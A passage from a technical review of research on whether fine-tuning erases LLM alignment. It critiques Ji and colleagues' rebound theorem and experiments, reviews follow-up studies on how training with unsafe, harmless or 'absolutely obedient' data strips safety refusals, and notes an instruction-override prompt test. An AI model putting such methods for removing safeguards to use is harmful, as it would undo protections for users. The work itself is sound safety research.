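The ratio of sizes appears here too, but with a minus sign. In the example, later data that raised the alignment loss by 0.1 would have to lower the pretraining loss by 0.001, so a small disturbance can't raise both losses. The published proof gives both changes the same sign because it drops a term from the pretraining calculation that is as large as the result. The measure γ also rises when compression improves, although Ji and colleagues interpret a rise as deterioration. With the missing term restored, their assumptions imply that unrelated later data would slightly improve the fit to the alignment data.

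Real models also learn from these datasets in sequence, and alignment training changes their behaviour a great deal because it comes last. If every example had equal weight, adding 10,000 alignment examples to a million documents would barely change a model's behaviour. A theory of joint compression is therefore a poor guide to what further training will do.

The theorem also does not predict rebound, even at face value. Increasing the alignment data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples makes k ten times smaller, so the alignment data should lose less of their advantage. In the spring analogy, more alignment data make a stiffer spring. The claim that more alignment leads to faster loss therefore depends on the experiments.

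### The resistance and rebound experiments

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues trained three Llama models with SFT and saved each one at three points. For each pair of saved versions, they trained the earlier version on the later one's answers and the later version on the earlier one's. Training the later version on the earlier one's answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. But the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If the earlier versions wrote simpler or more repetitive answers, those answers would be easier for any model to learn, with or without resistance.

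The rebound experiment used Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on two tasks. In one, the models learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier scored the results. In the other, they learned to answer safely from examples in the BeaverTails dataset, and another model scored their safety. Ji and colleagues trained the models with SFT on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive or safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones.

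Models with more positive training started with higher scores than those with less, but their scores fell faster under the opposing training and levelled off lower. Ji and colleagues attribute the rapid fall to rebound and the levelling off to resistance, because by then the models were close to their pretrained behaviour.

Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was also faster in the larger ones. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, that had been pretrained on more data. However, larger and better-trained models may simply learn faster from any new examples. When Ji and colleagues reversed the order, teaching negative reviews before positive ones, larger models again changed faster, which is hard to attribute to anything specific to alignment.

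Ji and colleagues used preference training only in the opposing stage. In an additional experiment on film reviews, they used DPO with negative reviews as the chosen answers and found the same pattern. This shows that preference training can undo what SFT taught, but not how long a preference learned through DPO or PPO would last.

### A higher start leaves further to fall

A strongly aligned model can lose more points than a weakly aligned one without being more fragile. The invented scores below show the percentage of safe answers from a model that scored 40% before alignment.

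| Opposing examples | Weakly aligned | Strongly aligned, same rate of loss | Strongly aligned, with rebound | Strongly aligned, more durable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 55% | 65% | 50% | 84% |
| 400 | 48% | 53% | 43% | 77% |
| 600 | 44% | 46% | 41% | 70% |

In the first two columns of scores, each set of 200 opposing examples removes half of the remaining gain from alignment. The strongly aligned model loses 25 points after the first set and the weakly aligned one loses 15, but the strongly aligned model stays ahead throughout. It falls below the weakly aligned model only in the column with rebound. A steeper initial fall is therefore weak evidence of fragility, and curves that cross are much stronger evidence.

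Ji and colleagues report that their curves cross, so the models differed in some way that their scores didn't capture. If the score alone determined how a model responds to further training, two curves would merge when they met.

A pull towards pretrained behaviour is only one possible explanation for the difference. Training on 10,000 positive reviews also teaches a model to write film reviews, which could help it learn from negative reviews more quickly than a model trained on only 1,000. Training on safe answers could likewise help a model learn from unsafe answers to similar questions. A pull towards pretrained behaviour also doesn't easily explain why the models with the most alignment training end up with the lowest scores, since all the models should return to the same behaviour.

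### What later studies of rebound found

The most direct follow-up confirms that alignment can disappear quickly, but not that more alignment makes it disappear sooner. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained base models with SFT on safe answers written by Qwen3-8B, then on unsafe answers from BeaverTails. The models returned rapidly to their original safety scores however long the safety training had lasted.

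That result fits the column of the invented table in which both models lose their gains at the same rate. Models with higher scores may have lost more points per step, but Huang and colleagues describe the rapid return as the same regardless of the length of training. They also found that models that had learned to give harmful advice lost the habit after a few steps of training on good advice. If misaligned behaviour is just as unstable, the cause of the instability can't be a general preference for unsafe behaviour.

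The variety of the safety data had a clearer effect. Huang and colleagues paired one set of harmful requests with four kinds of safe answer: a single fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, ordinary answers from Qwen3-8B, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower data reached lower safety scores. They also lost safety faster than models trained on more varied data that started from the same score, whether the later training used unsafe answers or harmless instructions.

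Their theory offers a reason for this. Let S be the probability that the model gives a safe answer. In the simplest version, for an answer of one token, SFT changes S at a rate proportional to S(1 − S) multiplied by the sum of two forces. The driving force depends on the new training data, and the rebound force depends on the model's current answers:

rebound force = −S × A + (1 − S) × B

A is the sum of the squared probabilities of the safe answers, given that the answer is safe, and B is the same sum for unsafe answers. If the model has only one way to refuse, A is 1. If it has ten equally likely ways, A is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. Suppose S is 0.9 and B is 0.1. The rebound force is then −0.89 with one refusal but only −0.08 with ten. Training on a new answer takes probability from the model's current answers, and a model with one stock refusal has all its safe behaviour in that one answer.

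The same theory gives no general reason to expect safer models to degrade faster. S(1 − S) shrinks as the safety score S approaches 1. For a model that refuses with a single stock response, the pull away from safety is about eight times weaker at a safety score of 99% than at 90%. The theory also assumes that training changes the model only slightly, and Huang and colleagues have not extended their account of rebound to DPO or other preference training.

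A model can also still differ from the original after its safety score returns to its old value. Huang and colleagues stopped the opposing training when each model's safety score was within half a percentage point of its original value, then measured how probable the model found the safe answers from its first stage of training. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 before any safety training. Once the score had returned, it was −1.152 for the model with a short first stage and −1.041 for the model with a first stage eight times as long. In the second case, a typical token of the safe answers was about 40% more probable than in the original model.

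This hidden difference affected later learning. When Huang and colleagues trained the models on safe answers again, those with the longest first stage relearned fastest. More alignment training therefore had a lasting benefit, even after its effect on the models' behaviour seemed to have disappeared.

Other work builds on elasticity but does not test whether the amount of alignment matters. Bach and colleagues found only a partial return towards pretrained behaviour after training on large-gradient examples. Llama was still closer to its aligned version (KL divergence of 0.14) than to its pretrained version (0.51).

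### When preference training varies in amount

The closest test of the claim for preference training comes from *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study with another purpose. *LoX* used DPO to align Llama 2 7B with different numbers of human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF. It then trained each model on school maths and tested it on 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o mini judged the responses.

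Before the maths training, every model gave harmful answers to at most 1% of the requests. Afterwards, the rate was 53% for the model aligned with 22,500 pairs, 32% with 32,800, 36% with 45,000 and 15% with 65,600. More preference training mostly made the refusals more durable, the opposite of rebound.

Perin and colleagues also compared the smallest and largest amounts using other datasets for the later training, and using another model, Mistral 7B. One of these datasets was Alpaca, and another had only ten examples, which taught the model to be "absolutely obedient". All the models in this table began with a rate of 0%.

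| Model and later training | Harmful answers after alignment with 22,500 pairs | Harmful answers after alignment with 65,600 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, school maths | 47% | 11% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 69% | 32% |
| Llama 2, obedience | 69% | 84% |
| Mistral, school maths | 12% | 22% |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 80% | 69% |
| Mistral, obedience | 48% | 37% |

The larger dataset did better in four of the six comparisons. The other two still matter, since the obedience examples are the closest thing here to opposing training, and with Llama they did more damage to the model with more alignment. But some of the differences are unreliable. Three runs of the obedience training on the more aligned Mistral model gave harmful-answer rates of 68%, 0% and 42%. The paper's figures for Llama after maths training also vary, with 33%, 47% and 53% given for the smallest dataset, and 11% and 15% for the largest.

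The models started with equal scores, which makes this a fairer comparison than the rebound experiment, but they did so because the test was too easy to tell them apart. The larger datasets also meant more training steps and a wider range of prompts, so the experiment can't show which of these made the refusals last.

Perin and colleagues also strengthened alignment without more data. They compared the model's parameters before and after alignment, and found the few directions that accounted for most of the change. They then pushed the aligned model's parameters further along those directions. For the Llama model aligned with 65,600 pairs, this reduced the rate of harmful answers after training on Alpaca from 32% to 9%, and after training on Dolly from 52% to 7%. This suggests that stronger alignment is not always more fragile.

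Before any later training, the method lowered an AI judge's rating of the model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5, and some of the model's refusals were just the word "No". The method also failed in one case, the Llama model with less alignment, where it raised the rate of harmful answers after obedience training from 69% to 81%.

Preference training doesn't guarantee durable refusals, either. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a version of Llama 3.1 aligned with DPO gave no harmful answers at first. After further training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, it gave harmful answers to 67.0% of harmful requests, and after 5,000 examples, to 67.9%. Its safety fell suddenly and then levelled off, like the curves in the rebound experiment. But the paper tested only one amount of alignment, so it can't show whether more would have made the fall faster or slower.

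### Opinions that training keeps or reverses

The history of a preference may matter more than its strength. Liu and colleagues trained models on mixtures of Democratic and Republican survey answers, then tested how easily further training could remove what the models had learned. They started with 11 Llama models that SFT had made anything from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, and gave each a second round of training with different mixtures of opinions.

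A second round of SFT, with mixtures that were 40% to 60% Democratic, could bring every model back to equal agreement with both parties. DPO with a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. When the sequence included GRPO, some models could not become neutral with any mixture.

The aims of the three methods explain much of this difference. SFT trains a model to match the proportions in the new data, regardless of its earlier preference. DPO multiplies the model's existing odds by a factor that depends on the labels. When the labels are perfectly balanced, that factor is 1, so ideal training would change nothing. With GRPO, a model that chooses the opposing answer 1% of the time will produce it in only about 8% of groups of eight, so training can rarely reinforce it. The learning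 rate for SFT was also 40 times that for DPO and GRPO. These results therefore show that DPO and GRPO were weaker at removing a preference, not that preferences learned through them last longer.

To test stability, Liu and colleagues trained each model on the answers of the party it agreed with less. The flip rate is the share of a model's partisan answers that changed to the other party's answer. The table groups the Llama models by their leaning after the first and last stages of their original training.

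| Leaning after first stage | Leaning after last stage | Flip rate, two stages | Flip rate, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Democratic | Democratic | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Republican | Democratic | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Democratic | Republican | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Republican | Neutral | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Democratic | Neutral | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Models that kept the same leaning throughout were more stable than those that changed leaning, especially after three stages. The exception was the models that went from Democratic to neutral, whose flip rate after three stages was as low as that of models that stayed Democratic.

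The groups may also differ in how strongly they lean Democratic. Any model with an agreement score above 0.6 counted as Democratic, so a model that had switched sides might be only mildly Democratic while a consistent one was almost wholly so. A mild leaning should be easier to reverse. Opposing training also returned a model that had switched sides to answers it had learned before, so Huang and colleagues' finding that models relearn quickly could explain the high flip rates.

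Resistance to training also differed from resistance to instructions. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposing party's answer. This flipped only 2% of answers from models trained first to be Republican and then Democratic, but 39% from models trained first to be neutral and then Democratic. A developer who tests a preference only with hostile prompts could conclude that it is secure when further training would easily reverse it.

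### Do the two findings conflict?

Ji and colleagues varied how much alignment a model received, while Liu and colleagues varied whether each stage of training agreed with earlier ones. The findings are compatible if models return easily to behaviour they have already learned. Safety training often works against habits from pretraining, much as training on Democratic answers worked against an earlier stage of training on Republican ones. Training against either would then return the model to its earlier behaviour.

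On this view, a preference that agrees with pretraining should last longer than one that contradicts it, so equally aligned models could differ in how durable their alignment is. Neither study tested this. Ji and colleagues trained models towards both positive and negative film reviews, but they did not measure which kind the pretrained models were more familiar with.

The findings would conflict if extra training in a consistent direction always made a preference less stable. Liu and colleagues found only a hint of this. Consistently partisan models had slightly higher flip rates after three stages than after two, by 0.05 for Republicans and 0.02 for Democrats. The two-stage and three-stage models were also trained with different methods, so the extra stage may not have caused these differences.

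### An experiment that could decide

A better test would give copies of one SFT model different amounts of preference training. The preference pairs should come from one pool of human judgements, with chosen and rejected answers that clearly differ in the behaviour being tested. One set of copies might train on 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 pairs each, with the same β. Another set might train on 20,000 pairs with different values of β, which would help separate the effect of more data from that of moving further from the starting model. A copy trained on shuffled labels would serve as a control.

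The pool matters because the kind of data can affect durability as much as the amount. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports that safety training lasted better when its data was unlike the later tasks, even when the researchers added other protections during the later training. If the larger datasets in the experiment also contained more varied prompts, their results might be due to variety rather than quantity.

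Matching the starting scores is harder, because more preference training usually produces a higher score. The researchers could save each model many times during preference training and choose versions with equal scores, such as one trained for several passes on 5,000 pairs and one trained for a single pass on 20,000. They could also give every model the same opposing training and start comparing them once each one's score had fallen to a common level, such as 70%. Huang and colleagues used this approach to compare how quickly models relearned. Either method needs a test on which no model scores close to 0% or 100%.

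The later training should use the same examples, order and learning rate for every copy. DPO would bias the comparison because each model normally serves as its own reference, so the KL penalty would hold the more strongly aligned copies close to a more strongly aligned starting point. SFT on the rejected answers avoids this, as does DPO with the original SFT model as the reference for every copy. Another set of copies should be trained on harmless data, since strongly aligned models might change less under one kind of later training but not the other.

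The researchers would need to repeat each run several times to detect small differences. People should also judge a sample of the answers, in case the automatic judge misses a change.

If the models' curves stayed together once their scores were equal, the apparent rebound would come from the higher starting score. If the models with more preference training then fell faster, Ji and colleagues' claim would hold for preference training too. If those models fell more slowly, the extra preference training would have made the behaviour more durable in a way the starting score didn't measure.
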